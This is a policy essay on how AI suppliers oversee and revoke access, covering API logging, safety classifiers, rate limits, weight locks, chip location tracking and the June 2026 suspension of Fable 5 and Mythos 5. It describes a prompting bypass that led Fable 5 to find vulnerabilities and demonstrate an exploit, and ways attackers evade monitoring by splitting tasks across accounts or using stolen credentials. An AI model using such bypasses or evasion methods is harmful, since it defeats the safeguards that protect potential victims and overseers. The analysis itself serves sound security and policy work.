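OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API in 2020 without publishing the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes a general safety argument for this kind of arrangement. Software is both information that a developer can share or withhold and a tool that people can use remotely, so a developer can let the public use a model without giving anyone a copy.

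According to Shevlane, the developer must restrict what people can do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Both are easier in the cloud, because a user can't delete a safeguard that runs on somebody else's computer.

In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone could have tried to turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5.

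### What an API supplier can do

An API supplier often knows little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card, which makes it hard to restrict only the intended people. When the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Checking every user's passport would have allowed a narrower response, but it would also have put off many customers and left Anthropic with a large amount of passport data to protect.

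A supplier of API access knows much more about what its customers do than a supplier of weights or hardware, at least if it keeps records. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic made it a rule to keep the model's prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. The rule also applies when customers reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

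Anthropic wanted the records because a single request may reveal very little. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, and that some attackers use stolen credentials. Suppose a bank's staff normally use its account to ask about loan documents during office hours, then someone starts using it at 3 a.m. to ask how to scan other companies' networks. Each question might come from an honest security engineer. The change is suspicious, but the supplier can notice it only if it has kept records of how the account was used before.

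Keeping the log for thirty days is a compromise between detecting slow attacks and limiting how many innocent customers are exposed if someone steals it. An attacker who spreads the work evenly over three months leaves only about a third of it in the log at any time, though Anthropic can keep the data longer if something prompts an investigation.

Filters work faster. Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers during a conversation and block the ones that look dangerous. Their main difficulty is that dangerous requests are rare. Suppose customers send 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that stops 95% of the dangerous requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones will block 950 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in twelve is dangerous. A stricter filter might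 stop 99% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones, which would catch 40 more dangerous requests but block about 90,000 more harmless ones.

That trade may well be worthwhile if one of the 40 requests could shut down a hospital network, but if any free model would have answered them, it harmed customers without any benefit. Anthropic chose an unusually strict setting for Fable 5 and accepted that it would block many reasonable requests.

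Even so, Amazon researchers found a prompting technique that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Before the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained another filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

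The 99% applies to one technique and doesn't measure how hard Fable 5 is to misuse in general. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal bypass of Fable 5, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

It isn't clear how much danger the new filter removed. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on four questions: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The June technique would have scored low on how far it took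 users beyond existing tools. Anthropic's response is a better example of the fourth power in the table, since the company could add a safeguard for every customer within weeks of learning of the problem, and nobody could keep using the old version.

Suppliers also set rate limits, which cap how much each account can use. Distillation takes far more exchanges than ordinary office work, but distillers can stay under the caps by spreading those exchanges over many accounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, and a cap low enough to stop them would also have stopped many programmers. How well rate limits work against distillation therefore depends on how well the supplier can tell when many accounts belong to one customer.

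### Weights: control before release

A developer that hands over weights has to do nearly all of its oversight beforehand. It can choose a trustworthy licensee and write a right of inspection into the contract, but it won't see the requests. It can send an improved version later, but only an honest licensee will install it, and if the weights are open, the developer doesn't know whom to send it to.

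The user also controls the safeguards inside the model. The Llama 2 experiment showed that fine-tuning can cheaply stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. A developer that expects this may prefer to make the model less capable of the dangerous task by leaving the relevant material out of its training data.

Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from training, and this lowers its new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. Its previous model scored 30%.

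The removal raises the model's failure rate on the test from 10% to 20%, but it takes away only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. If the developer publishes the weights, someone who wants a free model for hacking is still much better off than before.

A modest drop like this is plausible because most hacking skill is ordinary programming skill. A model that can find flaws to fix them can usually also find flaws to exploit, and no developer wants a coding model that has lost the ability to find and fix flaws. The method may be more useful in parts of biology, where a dangerous task can depend on specialised facts that few other users need.

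Research on smaller models suggests that removing material from the training data withstands fine-tuning much better than teaching the model to refuse or trying to erase the knowledge afterwards. But somebody with enough text on the subject and enough computing power can still train the knowledge back in. A capable model can also use information it never learned if the user pastes in the right documents or lets it search the web. For hacking, those documents are easy to find, and few people would need to restore the missing knowledge to a model that already scored 80%.

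A developer that releases an API first can watch how people misuse the hosted model and delay publishing the weights if the misuse is alarming. A week or two between the releases may reveal little, especially if patient attackers know the weights are coming and wait for them.

### Chips: location and quantity

A chipmaker knows who bought its chips, how many they bought, and where it shipped them. A company that rents out chips knows its customers' names, how many chips each one uses, and for how long. Neither ordinarily knows what customers use the chips for.

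A cloud provider can rule out some uses from the amount of computing a customer rents. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H200s for a month, and each one performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The total is about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The provider can be fairly sure that the customer hasn't trained a frontier model from scratch on those chips. But the customer could have been running one, and the bill wouldn't show whether it was used to summarise patient records or to attack a hospital.

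A company that rents out chips could demand to inspect what its customers run on them, but many customers rent chips because they want to keep their data and models private. The November 2026 rule on remote access mostly concerns where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters and how much computing the customer gets, which the company can find out without inspecting their work.

The rule depends on the exporter's "knowledge", as Morrison Foerster notes. A seller can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because American export law also counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, including when someone deliberately avoids the facts. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace who ultimately owns each buyer, wherever it operates, but a well-designed front company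 will have paperwork ready for that check.

High resale prices give smugglers a reason to produce such paperwork. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips were selling in China for around $1 million, close to double the American list price, so a smuggler could gross almost $500,000 extra on each one. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) listed alleged schemes involving $510 million of diverted servers and $160 million of exported or nearly exported chips, and questioned Nvidia's public statements about diversion.

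Nvidia responded to the pressure by vetting its buyers more closely. By July, it had removed more than half of its Asian customers from its approved list. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that the company sent inspectors to sites and telephoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine. It is harder for a buyer to fake a site than a form, but an inspector sees the site only on the day of the visit.

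On 30 November, Nvidia said neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery and is forming a team to assess the security risks of its products and customers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, BIS uses the records in its audits, and a new chief compliance officer will report to Jensen Huang and the board.

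The tool relies partly on server data and partly on how long messages take, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because no message travels faster than light. If a computer in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away by optical fibre. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. The chip also has to prove its identity with cryptography, or another chip near Singapore could reply in its place.

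Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city. Nvidia gave no start date. The tool now covers more than 100,000 chips, about a third of the number the United States agreed to authorise for Qatar alone.

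A more basic limitation is that verifying a chip's location doesn't identify who is using it. If a Malaysian neocloud secretly rents its servers in Johor to a Chinese developer, the chips will still pass the location test. Fleet Intelligence is a tool against smuggling, but enforcing the remote-access rule still depends on what the neocloud knows and admits about its customers.

The checks also take up honest buyers' time. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia, who supports measures against smugglers but worries about "vilifying an entire region". His customers had already passed background checks and now face another round. He would happily install the tool if it helped his customers get approval.

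### How well do APIs oversee their users?

A supplier that runs the model itself has more of the four powers than any other supplier, but a determined customer can weaken each of them.

False names are the most obvious way around a supplier's identity checks, and distillers have used resellers and front companies successfully. The supplier still sees the requests, so its filters work much the same whether or not it knows who the customer is. It can also restrict its most dangerous version to customers it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. These measures work better against hacking than against distillation, because a distiller's questions can look like anyone else's. Suppliers with much to lose from distillation therefore need to know who is behind an account, but so far they have often found out late.

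Splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces is harder to counter. Someone might ask for a program that lists the devices on a network, then one that tests passwords, and then one that copies files, using a different account for each. A supplier that keeps records can try to connect the requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues, as Anthropic does, for examining related interactions together.

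No supplier's log will contain the whole task if an attacker uses several suppliers or does the most incriminating parts with an open model run locally. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant misuse patterns, which could help if other developers do the same, but such reports won't cover the work done locally. At best, the attacker will need a supplier's model for the hardest parts, and those parts will be recognisable as misuse on their own.

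Some customers have zero data retention, which means the supplier keeps no prompts or answers after it has processed a request. These customers are usually established businesses that have passed some kind of check, and real-time filters still apply to them. But the supplier lacks the history it needs to recognise a harmful task split across several requests or the use of a stolen password, and established businesses are attractive targets for password theft.

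Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed ways to preserve the history without storing it themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns in data that the customer either stores itself or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a problem and can use this information to decide whether to act. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards soon afterwards. Its customers can also keep the records in their own cloud accounts, and warnings go directly to the customer's staff.

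Sending the warning to the customer makes sense if a thief has stolen a bank employee's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It makes much less sense if the bank's management is the problem, or if the customer is a foreign intelligence agency posing as a software company. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still cover all traffic, but it doesn't explain in its announcement how much it would learn from a warning. OpenAI's design gives it more to act on, but it may have to decide whether to cut off a hospital over an alert it can't read, and the hospital can clear itself only by volunteering some of the data.

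These designs exist because customers objected to the 30-day rule on privacy grounds. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, hospitals and law firms had found them impossible to adopt. Her headline slightly overstates the change, since retention was still the default in November and zero retention was a temporary option for eligible customers. Still, Anthropic changed an important safeguard within three months because customers wouldn't accept it.

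Letting customers hold the logs doesn't necessarily reduce oversight overall. Suppose 100 organisations are choosing between an API and open weights, and misuse is spread evenly among them. If the supplier insists on keeping the logs, 60 choose the API and the supplier detects half of the misuse among them. If customers hold the logs, 90 choose the API and the supplier detects only 40%. The supplier still catches more of the total misuse when customers hold the logs, 36% rather than 30%, because it can't monitor the organisations that choose open weights.

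Holding the logs gives a foreign ministry only partial control over its data. The storage services that Anthropic names belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Willing points out that where data is stored and whose laws apply can matter as much as how long anyone keeps it. The ministry's own encryption keys protect the stored records, but not a prompt that the model is still processing.

Oversight through APIs also gives a few companies detailed knowledge of what their customers are doing. A developer that serves most of a country's banks could learn which products they are planning and where their software is weak. It might use that knowledge to compete with them, or its government might demand access to it. Deleting records after 30 days limits how much data the developer accumulates, and having customers hold the logs reduces it further. Anthropic says it has never trained on business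 customers' data without permission.

But a customer mostly has to take the supplier's word for how it handles the rest. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong. Testing whether filters block attackers doesn't show which employees can read a bank's prompts, so customers would need a separate audit of that. A foreign bank might also want an auditor independent of the US government.

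## Revocability: what a supplier can take back

A supplier needs a way to cut off a customer if it detects misuse or its government tells it to stop serving them. Methods for doing this differ in speed (how soon the customer loses the capability), completeness (how much of it they lose) and selectivity (whether the supplier can cut off one user, or one kind of user, without affecting the rest). They also differ in who holds the power to use them, which may be the supplier, the cloud company that hosts the model, or a government.

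It can be hard to say who has the power to withdraw a model, because the technical ability to do it, the contractual right to demand it and the legal authority to order it often belong to different organisations. Suppose a foreign health ministry uses Claude through Amazon's cloud. Amazon can switch the model off. Anthropic may have a contractual right to make Amazon do so, but it has no access to the account where the model runs. The US government cannot switch the model off itself, but it can order either company to act, whatever they have promised the ministry. If the ministry had the weights on its own servers, Anthropic could not stop the model without the ministry's help, even with a contractual right and a court order.

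### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

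The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. That use fits awkwardly with the 2009 and 2014 rulings, under which using software on a remote server generally wasn't an export.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality, and passport checks on account holders would have solved only part of the problem. If an American bank built Fable 5 into a tool used by its staff in Chicago and Mumbai, Anthropic would see only one American customer. Greenberg Traurig warned such companies that a foreign employee's indirect access to the model could count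 as an export, even if the employee was in Chicago.

The government cited national security, and according to Anthropic, the letter gave no further explanation. The order reportedly came after Amazon's security team warned the White House about the bypass that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5 (InfoQ, 2026). Officials presumably feared that the bypass would give foreigners some of Mythos 5's hacking ability.

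Anthropic complied but objected. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. According to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026), the company also disputed that this was reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that holding every developer to the same standard would essentially stop new releases of frontier models.

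That last argument is strong if, as Anthropic believes, no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques. But how much a bypass matters depends on what the safeguards block, and Fable 5's blocked more than most. On 12 June, officials couldn't be sure how much further the technique went. A short suspension while they found out is easier to defend than a permanent ban, although an order without stated reasons is hard to contest.

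Politics may also have contributed to the order. Martin describes an existing dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over military use of Claude, which had led the Pentagon to put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the order. David Sacks wrote soon afterwards that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible, which suggests that the aim was not to punish the company for long.

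The government restored a group of American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return through the cloud companies later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look actively for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

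Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and it will assign staff to help. It will also show officials its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued work that began before the 18-day suspension, but the government still ended the suspension with a better view of Anthropic's future models than it had before.

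### How the suspension scores

The suspension was fast. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the letter. Switching off a hosted model is much quicker than that, so Anthropic probably spent most of the delay reading the order and deciding how to comply.

The cutoff was also nearly complete, since no customer had a copy of either model to run instead. But customers kept whatever the models had already produced. Someone who had used one to find a flaw in a hospital's software still knew about the flaw, and a distiller could still train another model on the answers it had saved. Both models had been out for only three days, which limited how much anyone could collect, and customers would have kept far more if the same order had come a year after release.

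Anthropic could withdraw these two models while keeping its others available, and it could later restore Mythos 5 to chosen organisations. But it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, which was the distinction the order most needed. The order therefore disrupted Americans too, and a government will hesitate to use a power that also cuts off its own banks and programmers. If developers build reliable nationality checks, the next such order would disrupt Americans less and therefore be more likely.

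Washington made the decision and Anthropic carried it out on its own service. On other services, the cloud companies mattered too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, mentions two versions of its models on Google Cloud, one that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. Only the host that serves a customer needs to act to cut that customer off, but a complete cut-off needs every host to act, which is why Greenberg Traurig told customers to check whether any provider was still sending requests to the suspended models.

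### Taking back a file

The other modes do worse on at least one of the measures, and usually on several.

| Mode | Speed | Completeness | Selectivity | Who can end use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Hours or less | All further use; customers keep past answers | Good for an account, poor for a nationality | Developer or cloud host, sometimes under government orders |
| Licensed weights, no lock | Depends on the licensee | Hard to verify | One licensee at a time | The licensee, perhaps under threat of a lawsuit |
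| Licensed weights with a lock | When the current key expires | All further use, unless someone breaks the lock | One licensee at a time | Whoever issues the keys |
| Open weights | Never | None | None | Each user, for its own copy |
| Hardware sale | Years | Support, parts and new chips; existing chips still work | One buyer, if it can't buy through others | The owner; the chipmaker only indirectly |
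| Compute rental | Minutes | The machines; the tenant keeps any model it has backed up | One tenant at a time | The owner of the chips, sometimes under government orders |

A developer can delete a published model from Hugging Face, but this only stops new downloads from that page. When LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices, but the weights kept circulating. With many open models, the developer has given up the legal right to withdraw the model as well as the technical ability. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers OpenAI's gpt-oss models, grants users "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights under copyright.

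A licence for closed weights can require the customer to delete them when the contract ends, as Google's terms do for the models it installs on customers' premises. But the supplier cannot tell from outside whether the customer has kept a copy. As with leaks, a hospital that hopes to buy next year's model has a good reason to comply. A customer that the supplier is cutting off for good no longer has that reason, so it is less likely to delete the weights, even though this is when the supplier most needs it to.

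Encryption could replace some of this trust. If the weights can be decrypted only on an approved chip, as OPAQUE's proposed standard is meant to ensure, the supplier could also make the key expire. The chip would then need a new key, and the supplier could revoke the model by refusing to issue one.

Choosing how long each key should last is difficult. If keys last 30 days and the supplier decides to cut off a customer at a random moment, the model keeps running for another 15 days on average. With one-day keys, the model stops within a day, but a hospital's system would also stop if it couldn't reach the supplier's server for a day. An installation with no outside connection can't receive keys remotely, so someone would have to bring one to the site, and the owner could refuse to let them in.

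A lock also has to work every time, because if an engineer extracts the decrypted weights even once, the copy will run on any suitable machine and the supplier can never revoke it. The lock is therefore more useful against a hospital that falls behind on its payments than against an intelligence service, which has the skill and motive to break it.

### What chips lose after the sale

A chip keeps working after it is sold, even if the chipmaker no longer wants to supply the buyer. The chipmaker can withhold software updates, technical support, spare parts and the next generation of chips, but these measures take time to hurt the buyer.

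Chips fail slowly enough that an owner who can't replace them would keep most of them for years. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, Meta recorded about 220 faults in chips or their memory over 54 days. If every fault had ruined a chip, an owner without replacements would lose about 9% of its chips a year and still have over 60% after five years. The real decline would be slower, because a restart fixes many faults and engineers can take parts from broken servers to repair others.

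Refusing service works faster on chipmaking machines, which need regular attention from the manufacturer's engineers. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use this against Chinese chip factories by requiring companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). An earlier version would have banned such servicing outright. Refusing service would be weaker against a data centre, because an AI server needs much less from Nvidia once it is running.

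Nvidia also attaches conditions to benefits that customers still want from it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

### Locks on chips

A chipmaker or government that could disable chips after sale would have something close to an API supplier's power. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who had designed chips, was planning a bill that would have regulators write rules for tracking chips after sale and would stop a chip from starting up if its owner lacked the right export licence. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

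Only the start-up lock would make a chip revocable. Officials might learn from tracking that a server meant for Johor is now in Shenzhen, but the server would keep working there. The information would still help them stop the next shipment or prosecute the seller.

A start-up lock would probably work much like a lock on weights. The chip would refuse to run without a current permit digitally signed by the chipmaker. Because every chip can have its own identity, the lock could target individual chips. But it wouldn't stop a running machine until the owner restarted it, unless the chip also checked its permit while running. Chips already sold without a lock could get one only through an update, which a smuggler wouldn't install.

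Nvidia has objected to remote disabling. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Reber accepted software that lets owners monitor their own machines, because they control it.

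The security objection is serious because anyone who stole the signing key, or found a flaw in the lock, might be able to disable chips in hospitals and power companies around the world. Mistakes would also be disruptive. If a faulty check stopped 0.1% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre each month, only 100 would stop, but a large training run often halts when a single chip fails. Engineers could reduce these dangers by having the lock slow a chip down instead of stopping it, or by requiring two organisations to approve each shutdown. Neither precaution would reassure a foreign buyer who worries mainly about the US government.

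Nvidia's objections apply much less to location checks, which the industry has criticised mainly because they might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him the company could do it, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports in its summary of the interview. Foster admitted that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

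The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, says tracking prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also complains that trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone has to deploy it worldwide, which is a catch-22. Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case by making its own location tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

### The Chip Security Act

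Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill took up the tracking half of Foster's plan. Chipmakers would have to include a way to verify a chip's location before they could export it.

The version Newsroom America describes is looser than that sounds. A company could comply through inspections of the buildings that house the chips, signed statements, or chips that respond to signals. Signed statements would add little, since a smuggler would sign a false one. Inspections suit data centres with no outside connection, but inspections are slow and need the host country's cooperation.

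An amendment that Huizenga (2026) proposed to the House defence bill in June would begin with a study of possible security mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them. The amendment covers chips "illegally diverted or accessed", so the study could look at remote use as well as smuggling.

The Act isn't yet law, but it is close to passing. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, together with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three. Leaders of both chambers had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval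 the plan needed, according to Faisal.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good. But as of 5 December its sponsors hadn't released the final text, and in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure removed from a defence bill. If the Act passes in the form Faisal describes, the Commerce Department will have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The United States would then know more about where its chips are but still couldn't turn them off.

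### What a cut-off costs the buyer

The ability to revoke a capability gives a supplier leverage only if the buyer would be worse off without it. How much worse off depends on the buyer's fallback, its best alternative after a cut-off.

Suppose a foreign company gets 100 a year in value from a frontier API. If it loses access, it can run an open model worth 70 a year, but setting that up takes three months, during which it has no service. It loses 25 in those three months and 22.5 over the rest of the year because the open model is worse, for a total of 47.5. The company should be willing to give up anything worth less than that to avoid a one-year cut-off. If the cut-off continues, it loses 30 in each later year.

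| Fallback | Loss in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Open model worth 70, ready after three months | 47.5 |
| Open model worth 90, ready after three months | 32.5 |
| Open model worth 70, ready at once | 30 |
| Open model worth 90, ready at once | 10 |

A supplier's leverage depends on how much worse the customer's fallback is and how long it takes to switch. A ministry could depend on AI for almost everything it does and still have little to fear from one supplier if an equally good one could take over the next day.

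By this standard, the June suspension put little pressure on most customers. Willison received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and customers had managed without Fable 5 until three days earlier. An order covering every American model would have threatened a foreign company much more, because its best fallback might have been a Chinese model that it wasn't ready to use.

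A holder of licensed weights is in a stronger position than an API customer, because the model still works after the supplier cuts off support. If frontier models improve steadily over the year and the newest is worth 130 by the end, the holder still gets 100 from its old copy. It loses only the improvements, which average 15 over the year, less than a third of what the API customer lost.

The advantage doesn't last, though. If open models improve at the same rate, the free one will be worth 100 after a year, the same as the holder's old copy. From then on, the holder does best by switching to open models and loses 30 a year, like the API customer. In this example, a licence without a lock protects the buyer for about a year. The protection would last longer if progress were slower or open models were worse.

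Owning chips protects a buyer differently. A company with enough chips can run any open model, so if a developer cuts off its access, it already has the hardware to switch to one. If the chipmaker stops supplying it instead, the company loses nothing immediately but falls behind competitors that can buy newer chips.

### Does obsolescence do the same job?

If AI improves quickly enough, a supplier might not need to take anything back. It could withhold the next model or chip and wait for the old one to become worthless. API access, weights and hardware would then all be revocable eventually, and the differences between them would matter less than they seem to.

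If the frontier model in the example gains 30 in value each year, a holder of licensed weights who gets no updates loses 15 in the first year and 30 in the second. At that rate, the holder takes just over two years to lose the 47.5 that the API customer lost in one. For the holder to lose that much in the first year, the frontier model's value would have to rise from 100 to 195, and open models would have to improve too slowly to help. Withholding updates would therefore give a supplier almost no influence over a buyer during a crisis lasting a few weeks.

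Faster progress in AI doesn't always make new models more valuable to the buyer. A hospital that uses its model only to draft discharge letters might hardly notice that the model was three generations old.

Technical progress can even benefit a buyer of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips aren't a permanent chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. It gives no figures for how fast this happens, and developers with the newest chips benefit from better methods too. But a server bought in 2024 can run much better open models today than it could when it was new, so its owner has become more capable even while falling further behind the frontier.

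Many of the worst uses depend on a model's absolute capability. Suppose an attack requires a model with an ability of 90, and a criminal has a copy of one with an ability of 100. That copy will still be good enough when the best model reaches 200, as long as the attack doesn't get harder.

Defenders can make the attack harder. If better models help software companies fix flaws, so that the ability an attacker needs rises by 10 a year, the criminal's copy stops being good enough after about a year. This is the best case for relying on obsolescence, but it applies mainly to hacking and assumes that victims install the fixes. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted at least a third of NHS trusts in England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier.

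In biology, defences improve much more slowly. Model weights that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would be about as dangerous in five years, unless new vaccines or better controls on laboratory supplies had reduced the risk. A supplier of API access could withdraw the model on the day it discovered the problem, but a developer that had published the weights would have to wait for those defences to improve.

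## How buyers respond to the risk of being cut off

Before signing, buyers can see that a supplier could cut them off. A ministry that expects trouble in three years can pay less now, rely less on the system or insist on having the weights. The power to revoke a capability therefore leaves the supplier with worse terms, even if the supplier never uses that power. Economists have studied a similar problem between companies since the 1970s.

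### Hold-up and who gets to decide

In a 1978 paper, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian imagined a printer who installs a press for a publisher for an agreed $5,500 a day. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can threaten to leave unless the printer accepts a little over $3,500, and the printer does better by giving in. Economists use the term hold-up for cases like this, where one side exploits a partner whose investments are worth little outside the relationship. A printer who expects this may decide not to buy the press.

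Oliver Williamson pointed out that competition among suppliers before a purchase doesn't prevent hold-up, in which the chosen supplier later exploits the buyer's dependence. A hospital might choose among six AI suppliers, but once it has connected one model to its records, tested it and trained its staff, the other five are much poorer substitutes. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) cites experts who say that Indian companies that change models won't quickly change back, because they would have to repeat their performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification.

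Even a detailed contract covers only the events the parties foresaw. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when something else happens, whoever owns the asset decides what to do, and that this affects how much each side invests. Suppose a hospital could spend 30 on adapting its software to a supplier's model and gain 50 from it. If the supplier owns the model and can later demand half the gain, the hospital would spend 30 to get 25, so it doesn't do the work. If the hospital held the weights, it would keep all 50 and go ahead. But the supplier would then earn less from improving the model for that hospital, so it might do less. Ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more, which in most AI deals is probably the developer.

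A developer with many thousands of customers and published prices would find it hard to pressure one hospital without other customers noticing. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a different problem because Anthropic wanted to keep selling. The decision came from a government that had no contract with the customers and no sales to lose.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Many international networks run through a few central companies, and a state with legal authority over those companies can use them to spy on other countries or shut them out. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. A few American developers and cloud companies hold a similar position in frontier AI.

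### How likely a cut-off has to be

In the earlier example, a frontier API was worth 100 a year to a company and an open model was worth 70, and losing the API set the company back 47.5 in the first year. Suppose both cost the same to use and the chance of a cut-off is q. The API is then worth 100 − 47.5q on average, which is more than 70 as long as q is below 63%. Hardly any buyer thinks the risk is that high, so an ordinary company should keep the API.

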